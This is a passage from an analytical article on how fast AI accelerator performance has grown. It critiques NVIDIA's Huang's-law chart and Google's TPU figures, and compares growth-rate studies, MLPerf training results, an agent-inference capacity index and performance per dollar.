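| Hopper (2022) | 4,000 | 8-bit, sparse | 6.5 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 20,000 | 4-bit, sparse | 5.0 | 2,500 | 2.5 |

The plotted values rise 1,053-fold, which is 139% a year or a doubling every ten months. The chart also includes a line for Moore's law. Doubling every two years would give a 16-fold rise over the same period. The comparison is loose because Moore's law describes transistor counts, while NVIDIA's points show arithmetic speed.

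The labels on the chart give the precision of each point but don't mention sparsity. Removing both effects gives

1,053 ÷ 2 ÷ 4 = 132, or 84% a year.

The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) made the precision adjustment only and got 263.

Blackwell also differs from the earlier chips on the chart in having two dies in one package, each about as large as a factory can make. Halving the gain again to count only one die leaves a 66-fold gain, or 69% a year. This per-die figure is better for judging how quickly chip technology improves, because a second die needs about as much silicon as the first. The package is the natural unit for comparing products, since a customer who buys a Blackwell GPU gets both dies.

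The narrower number format and the second die account for most of the fivefold gain from Hopper to Blackwell on the chart. Each contributed a factor of 2, which leaves 1.25 for everything else. Transistors per die grew by a similar factor, 1.3, from 80 billion in the H100, a Hopper chip, to 104 billion in Blackwell, which has 208 billion across its two dies.

The growth rate also depends on the starting generation. Volta's new matrix units, called Tensor Cores, made it nearly seven times as fast as Pascal, the generation before it. From Volta to Blackwell, dense 16-bit performance grew 53% a year per package and 38% per die. The adjusted line therefore bends after 2017, while the published line stays almost straight because sparsity, narrower formats and the second die arrived one after another.

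### Bill Dally's breakdown of the gain

An older version of the chart, from NVIDIA's chief scientist Bill Dally, starts with the K20X, a 2012 GPU. In slides for the 2021 MLSys conference, it showed a 317-fold gain in eight years. *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's own account by Merritt, says the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* was the first to call the trend Huang's law. The journalist Christopher Mims later used the name in a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* article based on Dally's data. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes that article.

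Mims defined the law as performance more than doubling every two years. That would require only a 16-fold gain in eight years, far less than the chart showed. So Huang's law has never had a fixed rate to test later chips against, although some analysts treat it as a successor to Moore's law. The bank MUFG, for example, titled a 2026 chart note *Huang's Law Replaces Moore's Law Using Software on a Chip*.

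By 2023 the chart extended to the H100 and showed a gain of just over 1,000-fold in ten years. Its axis is linear, so the first three chips lie almost on the bottom line. The axis is labeled for 8-bit integer operations, but the K20X's value of 3.94 TFLOP/s is for 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, divided the gain into four factors. Dally (2026), in *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, a lecture in Singapore, extended the chart to Blackwell and added a fifth factor.

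| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | about 13 (implied by the total) |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Second die | | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Better manufacturing accounts for only about 13% of the growth on a logarithmic scale in either version. Dally measured the manufacturing gain by performance per watt. Process names went from 28 nanometres to 4, which would imply a sevenfold improvement, but Dally calls those numbers "a little bit made up", and the spacing between a chip's wires shrank slightly less than threefold.

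The factor for complex instructions is possible to check. A GPU spends about 30 picojoules of energy fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its data, however much arithmetic the instruction does. A simple instruction that multiplies and adds once uses 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic, so the energy per operation is

(30 + 1.5) ÷ 2 = 15.8 picojoules.

The first Tensor Core instruction does 128 operations and uses 110 picojoules for the arithmetic:

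(30 + 110) ÷ 128 = 1.1 picojoules.

That is a 14-fold saving, close to the 12.5 in Dally's breakdown.

The factor for number formats is harder to reconcile with chip specifications. Dally counts a factor of 4 each time the width is halved, or 16 for going from 32 bits to 8, but that change normally raises a chip's peak only about fourfold. Dally's factor reflects how multiplication works: every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, as in long multiplication on paper. In Dally's energy figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one 0.2, a ratio of about 16. But a chip also has to move numbers around, and the energy needed for that falls only in proportion to their width.

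The specifications show how much speed a finished chip gains by switching format, while Dally's factor estimates how much designers saved by using narrower formats. His factors imply that moving from 16 bits to 4 gave an 8-fold gain, not a 4-fold one. On that basis, the 1,053-fold gain on the 2024 chart would fall to 66-fold even before adjusting for the second die.

Dally's breakdown is approximate. In the lecture, he valued the first two halvings at 4 each and the third at almost 4, which multiply to nearly 64, but he gave the total as 32. The breakdown also has no factor for increased power, even though the chart plots performance rather than performance per watt. In data from Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rated power of NVIDIA's best chips grew 8.6% a year, or about 2.7-fold over 12 years, so some of the gain that Dally credits to other sources must come from higher power.

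Still, the main conclusion is sound, and it weakens the case for a law. Most of the thousandfold gain came from a few design changes, and several of them can happen only once. Dally said NVIDIA had "kind of cheated a little bit" with the second die.

### Is it fair to mix precisions?

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to Huang's law because it mixes number formats from 16 bits down to 4, even though the narrower formats can do less. They consider it implausible that the number of bits could keep shrinking, and find that mixing formats nearly doubles the estimated rate of progress.

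The defence is that people do use the narrower formats. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so rounding errors would ordinarily be large. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit scale factor, with a further 32-bit factor for the whole array. The block factors raise the storage to 4.5 bits per number. NVIDIA reports nearly the same accuracy as with 8 bits, whereas Dally's lecture compared NVFP4 with 6-bit formats. The Next Platform also accepts that lower precision need not harm language models much.

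Training results support part of this defence. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs used 4-bit arithmetic to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of Hopper GPUs using 8-bit arithmetic. That gain lies between the fivefold increase on the peak chart and the 2.5-fold increase in peak at a fixed precision. The 4-bit format probably helped, but so could better memory, networking and software. NVIDIA says the next chip, Blackwell Ultra, raised the training gain over Hopper to as much as 4.2-fold, while its dense 4-bit peak is 7.5 times Hopper's dense 8-bit peak.

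The case for counting sparsity is weaker. Dally argues that neural networks naturally contain many zeros, but *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), says that "no one uses" the sparsity behind NVIDIA's headline figures. A reader interested in existing AI workloads therefore has good reason to remove the factor of 2 for sparsity, but can reasonably keep some of the factor for precision.

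The objection applies much more strongly to extrapolation. Between 2020 and 2024, the move from 16 bits to 4 contributed a factor of 4, or 41% a year. Two more halvings would leave one bit per number. Dally proposes better formats, including a logarithmic one that reduces the largest rounding error of a 4-bit number from 13% to 9%. That makes four bits more useful but doesn't by itself raise the peak. If the 139% rate continued for another decade, GPUs would become about 6,000 times as fast, compared with about 190 times at 69%.

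### Rubin and the change of unit

Slides from NVIDIA (2025) list a 4-bit peak of 50,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Adding that to the 2024 chart would make the total gain about 2,600-fold in ten years, or 120% a year.

The measure changes again at the new point. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's dense peak at 35,000 TFLOP/s and describes 50,000 as an "effective" rate, which depends on a feature that replaces the old sparsity. In its slides, NVIDIA describes a rack of Rubin GPUs as 3.3 times as fast as a rack of Blackwell Ultra GPUs, but this compares Rubin's effective rate with Blackwell Ultra's dense peak. With dense peaks for both, the gain is 35,000 ÷ 15,000, or 2.3-fold.

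SemiAnalysis also explains how Rubin reaches 3.5 times the dense peak of the original Blackwell. Rubin has 1.4 times as many processing blocks, each block does twice as many operations per clock tick, and the clock runs 1.25 times as fast. None of the gain comes from fewer bits or more dies.

The slides include 8-bit training figures, so performance can be compared at the same precision. The Rubin rack's 1.2 exaFLOP/s (1.2 million TFLOP/s), divided among its 72 packages, is about 16,700 TFLOP/s each. Hopper's dense 8-bit peak in 2022 was 2,000 TFLOP/s. If the Rubin figure is also dense, as it appears to be, performance grew 70% a year per package and 43% a year per die over four years.

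NVIDIA has also changed how it counts GPUs. In 2025 it planned to count each die separately, so the rack with 72 Rubin packages became "NVL144", a change that Patel and colleagues mocked. By that count, one Rubin GPU would peak at 25,000 TFLOP/s, only 25% above the 20,000 plotted for a whole Blackwell package. By its March 2026 keynote, NVIDIA was calling the rack "NVL72" again.

That keynote moved from single chips to whole systems. A video in it, transcribed by NVIDIA (2026), starts with the DGX-1 and ends with the Rubin platform and the claim of "40 million times more compute in just ten years". The DGX-1 was a 2016 computer with eight Pascal GPUs and a peak of 170 TFLOP/s. One Rubin rack reaches 3.6 exaFLOP/s, which is 21,000 times that peak. *NVIDIA GTC 2026 Conference* (jazracherif, 2026) gives 60 exaFLOP/s for a full installation of 1,152 GPUs. That is 353,000 times the DGX-1's peak,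 and a factor of 144 comes from having more GPUs. The claimed 40 million is still about 113 times larger than the increase in peak speed, and the keynote doesn't define "compute".

NVIDIA increasingly measures progress in tokens. Beside the peak chart, a second chart in the 2024 slides shows energy per token falling 45,000-fold in eight years (42,500-fold by the plotted values), from 17,000 joules on Pascal to 0.4 on Blackwell. The workload is a language model with 1.8 trillion parameters. Nobody had such a model in 2016, so the first point must be a calculation and not a measurement from that year. The Next Platform relays Huang's comparison of 17,000 joules with running two light bulbs for two days, but that much energy would run two 60-watt bulbs for only a little over two minutes.

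Measures of this kind can rise much faster than peak FLOP/s because they also include memory, networking and software. In the 2026 keynote, Huang showed the token output of a one-gigawatt data center rising 350-fold in two years, whereas neighbouring generations on the peak chart never differ by more than sevenfold. Outside tests support large gains in generating text. NVIDIA's *GTC26 San Jose Highlights* (2026) cites SemiAnalysis results in which performance per watt improved nearly 50-fold with Blackwell Ultra. But no single multiple describes the hardware, because the gain depends on the model and on how quickly each user needs a reply. Huang's own chart has a different gain for each price and speed of service.

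In NVIDIA data reproduced by BOND, an investment firm, the computing power available for a fixed budget rose about 225-fold over the same five generations. That is less than the rise in the peak chart because the same money bought a quarter as many GPUs by the end.

### Google's five generations of TPUs

Google's figures come from some of the engineers behind the 2018 TPU article, including David Patterson. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes both the individual chips and "pods", supercomputers made by linking thousands of chips directly.

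| | TPU v2 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 | TPU v5p | Ironwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
| 16-bit peak per chip (TFLOP/s) | 46 | 123 | 275 | 459 | 2,307 |
| 8-bit peak per chip (TFLOP/s) | none | none | none | 459 | 4,614 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip (GB/s) | 700 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,765 | 7,300 |
| Chips per pod | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,960 | 9,216 |
| Pod peak (TPU v2 = 1) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 350 | 3,600 |
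| Pod peak per watt (TPU v2 = 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 29.3 |

The abstract and conclusion give a 100-fold gain per chip, which compares TPU v2's 16-bit peak with Ironwood's 8-bit peak. The body of the article notes the difference in precision and gives the 16-bit gain as 50-fold. According to Patel and Singh, Ironwood was the first TPU with dedicated 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which explains why 8-bit work ran no faster than 16-bit work on TPU v5p.

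The 3,600-fold gain for the pod includes the same change of format. Separating the factors also shows that the source of growth changed:

| | 2017–2023 | 2023–2025 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per pod | 35 | 1.03 | 36 |
| Faster chips at 16 bits | 10 | 5.0 | 50 |
| Change from 16 to 8 bits | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total gain | about 350 | about 10 | about 3,600 |

On a logarithmic scale, joining more chips accounts for 44% of the total gain, faster 16-bit arithmetic for 48%, and the change of format for 8%. Bigger pods contributed more than faster chips until 2023, but pods hardly grew after that. Google's next training chip, the TPU 8t, will come in pods of 9,600 chips with nearly three times the computing power of the current pods, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The added chips can account for only 4% of that increase, so almost all of it must come from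 faster chips or another change of format.

The tenfold gain in peak performance per chip up to 2023 came partly from adding multipliers. TPU v2 had two grids of 128 by 128 multipliers and TPU v5p had eight, a factor of 4, so the peaks imply that the clock ran 2.5 times as fast. Ironwood's fivefold gain at 16 bits includes the effect of a second die, and the gain per die is 2.5-fold.

Jouppi and colleagues call the 3,600-fold gain "nearly 100%" a year. That is much too low, since doubling every year for eight years gives only 256-fold. The correct rate is

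3,600^(1/8) − 1 = 178% a year.

With 16-bit arithmetic throughout, the pod's growth was 155% a year and the chip's was 63%.

The choice of chips also affects the result. Jouppi and colleagues leave out Trillium, the generation before Ironwood, because it focused on inference (running trained models). Yet Google's launch announcement, *Ironwood* (2025), described that chip as the first TPU designed specifically for inference. Including Ironwood is defensible because it came in huge pods suited to training, but without it the series would end in 2023, with a tenfold gain per chip and a 350-fold gain per pod.

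### Power, memory and useful work in a TPU pod

The pod's rated power rose 123-fold and its peak performance per watt rose 29.3-fold, which together give the 3,600-fold gain in peak performance. Each chip uses about 3.4 times as much power as in 2017. At a fixed 16-bit precision, peak performance per watt rose only 15-fold, or 40% a year.

These are still peak figures, but the article also includes a measure of actual use. For each operation performed in service, Ironwood's electricity caused 3.7 times less carbon emissions than TPU v5p's, while peak performance per watt rose 5.6-fold. One possible reason for the gap is that Google runs only part of its work at 8 bits. The 16-bit peak per watt rose 2.8-fold, and 3.7 lies between the two peak figures. The article's example of these emissions gives 83 million metric tons for training the language model GPT-3, but the calculation it shows comes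 to 83 million grams, which is 83 metric tons.

Memory grew more slowly than arithmetic. Each chip's memory capacity rose 12-fold and its bandwidth 10-fold, so its balance point for 16-bit arithmetic rose from 66 to 316 operations per byte. Connections within the pod fell further behind, with the bandwidth between its two halves rising 39-fold while its 16-bit peak rose 1,800-fold. A job that constantly exchanges data among all the chips would have gained much less than the headline figure.

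Failures apparently wasted little of the larger pods' capacity. Google measures "goodput", the share of running time spent making real progress on training. It was 97% for Gemini 1.0, trained on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, trained on several pods of TPU v5p. Goodput doesn't measure how close the chips come to their peak speed while they are running.

Jouppi and colleagues use the growth to argue against the "accelerator wall", the idea that after the first generations of a specialized chip, most further gains come from Moore's law. The 3,600-fold figure is poor evidence against that idea because it includes a 36-fold increase in the number of connected chips. Even the 50-fold gain per chip would need to be adjusted for better manufacturing, larger chips and higher power, and the article doesn't give transistor counts.

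Their other argument, that a specialized chip need not become obsolete quickly, has better support. Google kept the basic design of TPU v2 through Ironwood even though the workload changed almost completely. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, did not exist when Google deployed TPU v2 but made up 74% of Google's TPU workload in 2026.

### The two makers' choices compared

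| | NVIDIA's 2024 chart | Google's TPU series |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one GPU package | one chip and a whole pod |
| Precision | 16-bit to 4-bit | 16-bit to 8-bit |
| Sparsity | included from 2020 | not used |
| First machine | 2016 GPU without Tensor Cores | 2017 chip that already had matrix units |
| Headline gain | 1,000-fold | 100-fold per chip, 3,600-fold per pod |
| Argument | GPUs improve much faster than Moore's law | a stable, specialized design can keep improving |

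NVIDIA's unit suits a company that sells GPUs, and Google's suits one that builds and runs entire systems. Dally made a similar division between chips and systems in the 2026 lecture, where he said the computing needed to train a leading model had grown 10 million-fold since 2012. He attributed a factor of 5,000 to faster GPUs and a factor of 2,000 to using more of them at once.

The headline rates per chip are 139% a year for NVIDIA and 78% for Google, but Google's chips improved faster when both are compared over the same years and at the same precision. From 2017 to 2025, the dense 16-bit peak of NVIDIA's best GPU rose 18-fold, from 125 to 2,250 TFLOP/s, or 44% a year. Google's rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,307 TFLOP/s, or 63% a year. Google's rate was higher because its chip started at little more than a third of the speed of NVIDIA's and was almost level with it by 2025.

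## How fast AI chips improve, measured across many chips

NVIDIA and Google each chose five of their own chips for their charts. Other researchers have fitted growth rates to much larger sets of chips, and their estimates of yearly growth in peak performance range from 23% to 69%. Over ten years, the lowest rate gives an 8-fold gain and the highest a 187-fold gain. These researchers all use published specifications, but they differ over which chips to include and whether the matrix units introduced in 2017 continue the earlier trend or start a new one.

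### 102 GPUs from one maker

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 GPUs that NVIDIA released for data centers between 2007 and 2025. They left out gaming and laptop models, along with "superchips" that combine a GPU with a general-purpose processor. Where NVIDIA's documents had gaps, they used online databases or calculated peak performance from the number of arithmetic units and the clock rate. The peak figures assume the boost clock, which a chip can't sustain for long, as with Intel's Turbo mode.

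They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure, once for all the GPUs and once for 18 that were the best of their year.

| Measure | Growth, all GPUs | R² | Growth, best of each year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 62.3% | 0.91 | 68.7% | 0.98 |
| 32-bit peak | 51.4% | 0.88 | 57.8% | 0.96 |
| 64-bit peak (GPUs with many 64-bit units) | 40.1% | 0.94 | 41.2% | 0.94 |
| Rated power | 4.6% | 0.16 | 8.6% | 0.73 |

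Across all the GPUs, 16-bit peak performance doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit peak performance every 1.67 years. Counting sparsity would add about 10 percentage points to either growth rate.

The R² of 0.16 means release date explains very little of the variation in GPU power. A standard expansion card can draw only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300. But the best GPU went from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. The 4.6% rate therefore averages a few top models' large increases with the nearly flat power ratings of the other GPUs.

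The 64-bit performance of NVIDIA's best GPUs peaked in 2022 and then fell, as the company gave the space on the chip to AI arithmetic. The B300 of 2025 has too few 64-bit units to qualify for the series, so the line ends before the steepest drop, and the 64-bit rate doesn't include it. AMD's best GPU of that year does 64-bit arithmetic 63 times as fast as the B300.

### Which chips count

Growth looks much slower in wider collections of chips. Rahman used Epoch AI's database in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) and found 36% growth a year at 16 bits, with a similar trend at 32 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who compare their results with this study and an earlier one from Epoch AI, give the 32-bit rate as 28%. The economists Martin Baily, David Byrne, Aidan Kane and Paul Soto found 23% in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025).

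| Study | Chips | Matrix units | 16-bit growth | 32-bit growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-center GPUs | continue the old series | 62% | 51% |
| Epoch AI | over 170 accelerators from many makers | separate series | 36% | 28% |
| Baily and colleagues | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs of every class | left out | | 23% |

Epoch AI includes a GPU or TPU if someone used it to train a notable AI model, if a major cloud company rents it out for machine learning, or if its maker clearly designed it for that work. Baily and colleagues used a general GPU catalogue that also covers laptop models. Laptop GPUs are limited by battery power and price, so including them can flatten a trend line even while the best chips improve quickly. The same effect probably lowered Shape of Code's growth rates for general-purpose processors.

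Each chip model counts once in all of these fits, as far as the published methods show, however many units the maker sold. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that Epoch AI's approach gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use, but their own dataset has a milder version of the problem. It lists 16 models from NVIDIA's Ampere generation of 2020 and only four from Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra, so Ampere has about four times the influence regardless of sales. Weighting each model by units sold would instead measure how fast the typical chip in use has improved.

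Restricting the data to NVIDIA is easy to defend, because the company has over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs. It does hide how fast the competition caught up. In 2017 NVIDIA's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's at 16 bits, and by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's 16-bit peak rose 18-fold over those years, so AMD's must have risen

18 × 5.1 × 1.12 ≈ 103-fold,

or 78% a year against NVIDIA's 44%. AMD started from further behind and added its own matrix units in 2020. GPU market share also ignores Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of TPUs through the chip company Broadcom at roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026.

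### Whether a new technology starts a new line

The choice of series can matter more than the choice of chips. Suppose a maker releases a chip every two years, and its ordinary arithmetic units double in speed each time. From 2016, its chips also have matrix units, which are eight times as fast as the ordinary units.

| | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary units | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
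| Matrix units | | | | 64 | 128 | 256 |

Fitting the two rows separately gives growth of 41% a year for each. Fitting a line to the best available speeds (1, 2, 4, 64, 128, 256) gives 85% a year. The fit looks excellent, with an R² of 0.95, but nothing in the table grew that fast apart from the single jump. If the maker carried on as before, its 2030 chip would reach 8,192, while the 85% line would predict about 160,000.

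Epoch AI treats matrix units as a separate series, and Rahman mentions them as an improvement on top of the 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the series because the two kinds of unit compete for the same space on a chip. Combining them better describes what a buyer could get, since anyone training a model in 2020 would have used the fastest part of the chip.

For extrapolation, though, the jump is a problem, and NVIDIA's real data contain a large one. In 2007 its best GPU, the C870, had a 32-bit peak of 0.35 TFLOP/s. In 2016 the P100 reached about 9.5, half its 16-bit peak, which is growth of 44% a year. A year later the V100 reached 125 at 16 bits, thanks to Tensor Cores and the narrower format. The B300 reached 2,250 in 2025, which is again 44% a year. (The B200 had the same peak in 2024, and ending the series there gives 51%.) The whole gain is therefore

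27 × 13 × 18 ≈ 6,300,

where the 13 comes from a single year. The fitted 69% is a fair average for the period, but neither long stretch grew nearly that fast. Without another invention on the scale of Tensor Cores, 44% to 51% would be a better guess for the future, and it is much closer to Epoch AI's 36%. Del Sozzo and colleagues also doubt that their rates will continue, because much of the progress came from steps such as lower precision and multiple dies, which may soon bring diminishing returns.

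Their objection to Huang's law, that it mixes precisions, also applies in part to their own 16-bit series, which uses 32-bit peaks for the years before 2016. They argue that the older GPUs had to run 16-bit work on 32-bit hardware, and say they don't assume the number of bits will keep falling. The 32-bit series has a similar weakness because, from 2020, it uses the Tensor Cores' rate for TF32, a format that keeps only 19 bits of each number.

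US export rules for AI chips use a measure that avoids most of this. It multiplies a chip's peak rate by the number of bits and takes the highest result. The B300 gets 36,000 at both 16 bits (2,250 × 16) and 8 bits (4,500 × 8), so doubling the speed by halving the precision doesn't raise the score. It gets 56,000 at 4 bits because its 4-bit rate is more than three times its 8-bit rate. NVIDIA's H200, which the United States agreed in December 2025 to let approved foreign customers buy, scores about 15,800. The B300 scores 3.5 times as high as the H200 and is 2.3 times as fast at 16 bits.

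### What the margin of error covers

A reader can approximate the 90% confidence intervals in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study from the number of chips n, the R² and the slope b of the fitted line:

standard error of b ≈ b × √((1 − R²) ÷ (R² × (n − 2))).

For the 16-bit peak of all 102 GPUs, b is ln 1.623, or 0.484, with a standard error of 0.015. The interval extends about 1.66 standard errors on either side of b, which gives growth of 58% to 66% a year. The same calculation for the best GPU of each year gives 63% to 74%. The published intervals may differ slightly, because Del Sozzo and colleagues used a version of the standard error that allows for wider scatter in some years than others.

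Both versions assume that growth was constant and that each chip is an independent observation. But chips in the same family aren't fully independent. Every Hopper board in the dataset, for example, uses the same silicon design, with either 14,592 or 16,896 of its 18,432 32-bit units available. Treating only the dataset's 12 families as independent would widen the interval to between 49% and 77%. Even that interval excludes Epoch AI's 36%, so chance can't easily explain the difference between the studies.

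A confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of chips, errors in the specifications, or the decision to join two series. In the invented example, the 90% interval around the combined rate of 85% runs from 58% to 116%, which excludes the 41% rate at which both kinds of unit actually improved.

A better model allows for a jump and a change of slope at a date T:

ln(value) = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T),

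where D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures the jump and d the change in the growth rate. In the invented data, with T at 2016, c is ln 8 and d is zero, so the maker had one eightfold jump and no acceleration. With real data, a confidence interval for d that excludes zero is evidence that the slope changed. The date should come from outside the data, such as the launch of Tensor Cores in 2017. An analyst who tries every year and keeps the one with the biggest break needs a stricter test, since random scatter alone will usually produce something that looks like a break.

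### Training speed in MLPerf

MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is the longest-running record of delivered performance. Its training tests measure how long a complete system takes to train a given model to a set quality. This partly settles the argument about precision, because using 4-bit arithmetic helps a team only if the model still reaches that quality.

These results need careful reading because the headline figure is usually the fastest time, and companies enter bigger systems every round. The times below, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, come from NVIDIA's accounts of the November 2025 and June 2026 rounds. The first time is calculated from the 2.7-fold speed-up NVIDIA reported between rounds.

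| Round | GPUs | Minutes | GPUs × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0 (June 2025) | 2,496 | about 27 | about 67,000 |
| v5.1 (November 2025) | 2,560 | 18.79 | 48,100 |
| v5.1 (November 2025) | 5,120 | 10 | 51,200 |
| v6.0 (June 2026) | 8,192 | 7.07 | 57,900 |

The record time improved 3.8-fold in a year, but the number of GPUs rose 3.3-fold, so performance per GPU improved by only about 16%. Between the first two rows, where the systems are nearly the same size, performance per GPU rose 42% without a new chip generation. NVIDIA credits 4-bit training methods and better software. Part of that gain was lost in the later records because large systems lose more time to communication.

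That loss can be large. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* lists results for the language model DeepSeek-V3 in which using 16 times as many of NVIDIA's GB200 chips (8,192 instead of 512) made training only 8.3 times as fast. Each chip did about half as much useful work in the larger system. A fair comparison of two chips therefore needs the same number of each.

The latest round, v6.1, came out in November 2026 and included the first results for NVIDIA's Rubin generation. NVIDIA (2026) compared Rubin with the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra system, using equal numbers of GPUs. Rubin was twice as fast on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast on the other six tests. The geometric mean of the seven speedups is 1.56, while peak dense 4-bit speed rose 2.3-fold. The cloud company CoreWeave compared Rubin with the older GB200 on DeepSeek-V3, using 256 GPUs of each kind, and measured a 2.7-fold speedup.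 Peak speed rose about 3.5-fold between those two generations. So measured training speed has recently grown more slowly than peak speed, and the gap was smallest for DeepSeek-V3, the largest model. The gap is also smaller for running models than for training them. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in September's inference tests.

Chips keep getting faster after they go on sale because their software improves. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, AMD gained about 20% on unchanged hardware and NVIDIA between 20% and 85%, depending on the model. Comparing a new chip with last year's result for the old one therefore overstates the gain from the new design, because the difference also includes a year of software work. Testing both in the same round removes most of this error, but it can understate the new chip's advantage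 because engineers have had less time to tune programs for it. NVIDIA has already beaten its official entries in three Rubin tests by rerunning them with newer software, though MLCommons has not verified those results.

MLPerf can't yet provide a line as long as the textbook's, because its tests don't last. Llama 3.1 405B is not among the seven tests in v6.1, and MLCommons (2026) had added DeepSeek-V3 only in June, to reflect the spread of models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. In its chart of progress, MLCommons (2025) therefore starts each new test on a line that represents Moore's law. The chart can show whether results on a test have since improved faster than Moore's law, but the height at which each test starts is an assumption. SPEC's linking factors, despite their faults, come from machines that ran both versions.

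Another complaint, made in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, is that participants often submit software built for the benchmark, which doesn't reflect real-world performance. SemiAnalysis runs a competing benchmark, but SPEC's experience with matrix300 and libquantum suggests the worry is reasonable.

### Capacity for running AI agents

Training benchmarks are a poor measure of how well chips run AI agents, which work through long tasks and have to keep a lot of earlier text available. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index for Epoch AI that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI then applied the index to all the AI chips sold so far. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

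Both figures describe the total stock of chips, so they include growth in the number of chips. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 removes that growth and gives 1.77, so each unit of peak computing power could serve 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

According to the news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the combined capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. The index estimates agent capacity, which is how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this workload one GB300 counts as eight H200s, although its 8-bit peak is only about 2.3 times as high. Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips made up half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its agent capacity. Chips that support low precision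 also score higher on the index, so part of the eightfold gain may have the same source as the steep line on NVIDIA's own chart.

The 90% range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold. It doesn't cover software, which the index leaves out by design. It measures what the hardware could do with mature programs. When Epoch AI checked it against the language model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half of the predicted throughput. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would be unaffected. But if only the Blackwell chips did, and they were still a negligible part of the stock in 2025, growth would have been

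4.6 × (0.27 + 0.73 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.9-fold,

hardly more than the growth in peak computing power. The true figure probably lies between 2.9 and 4.6, since older chips have had more time for tuning but are unlikely to reach their full potential either.

A shortfall is likely on this kind of work. SemiAnalysis describes running agents as a problem for the whole system. Software must send each request to a machine that already holds the relevant context, move stored context between machines, and shift whatever doesn't fit in a GPU's memory to slower storage. A chip's specifications don't measure how well it does any of this.

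Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The index rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but the rise from the GB300 to Rubin is about 2.2-fold.

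## What a dollar of AI hardware buys

AI chips have become more expensive as well as faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the release price of NVIDIA's best data-center GPU rose 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, so buyers paid for part of the gain in speed. Charts of performance per dollar account for this. The most detailed one comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. Other researchers have found rates between 30% and 41%, but their estimates cover different periods and count different things as performance and as price.

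### Weighting chips by their sales

Rather than count each chip model once, Epoch AI estimates how many of each of 24 chips companies sold in every quarter, and calculates

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units) ÷ Σ (price × units).

A chip's price times the number of units sold is what buyers spent on it, so the formula averages performance per dollar across chips, weighting each chip by its share of spending. A score of 1 equals the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

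| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Spending (billion dollars) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 1.76 | 15.51 | 27.3 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2.33 | 32.03 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.34 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.63 | 9.6 |
| Other | 2.42 | 9.00 | 21.8 |
| Total | | 60.12 | 139.8 |

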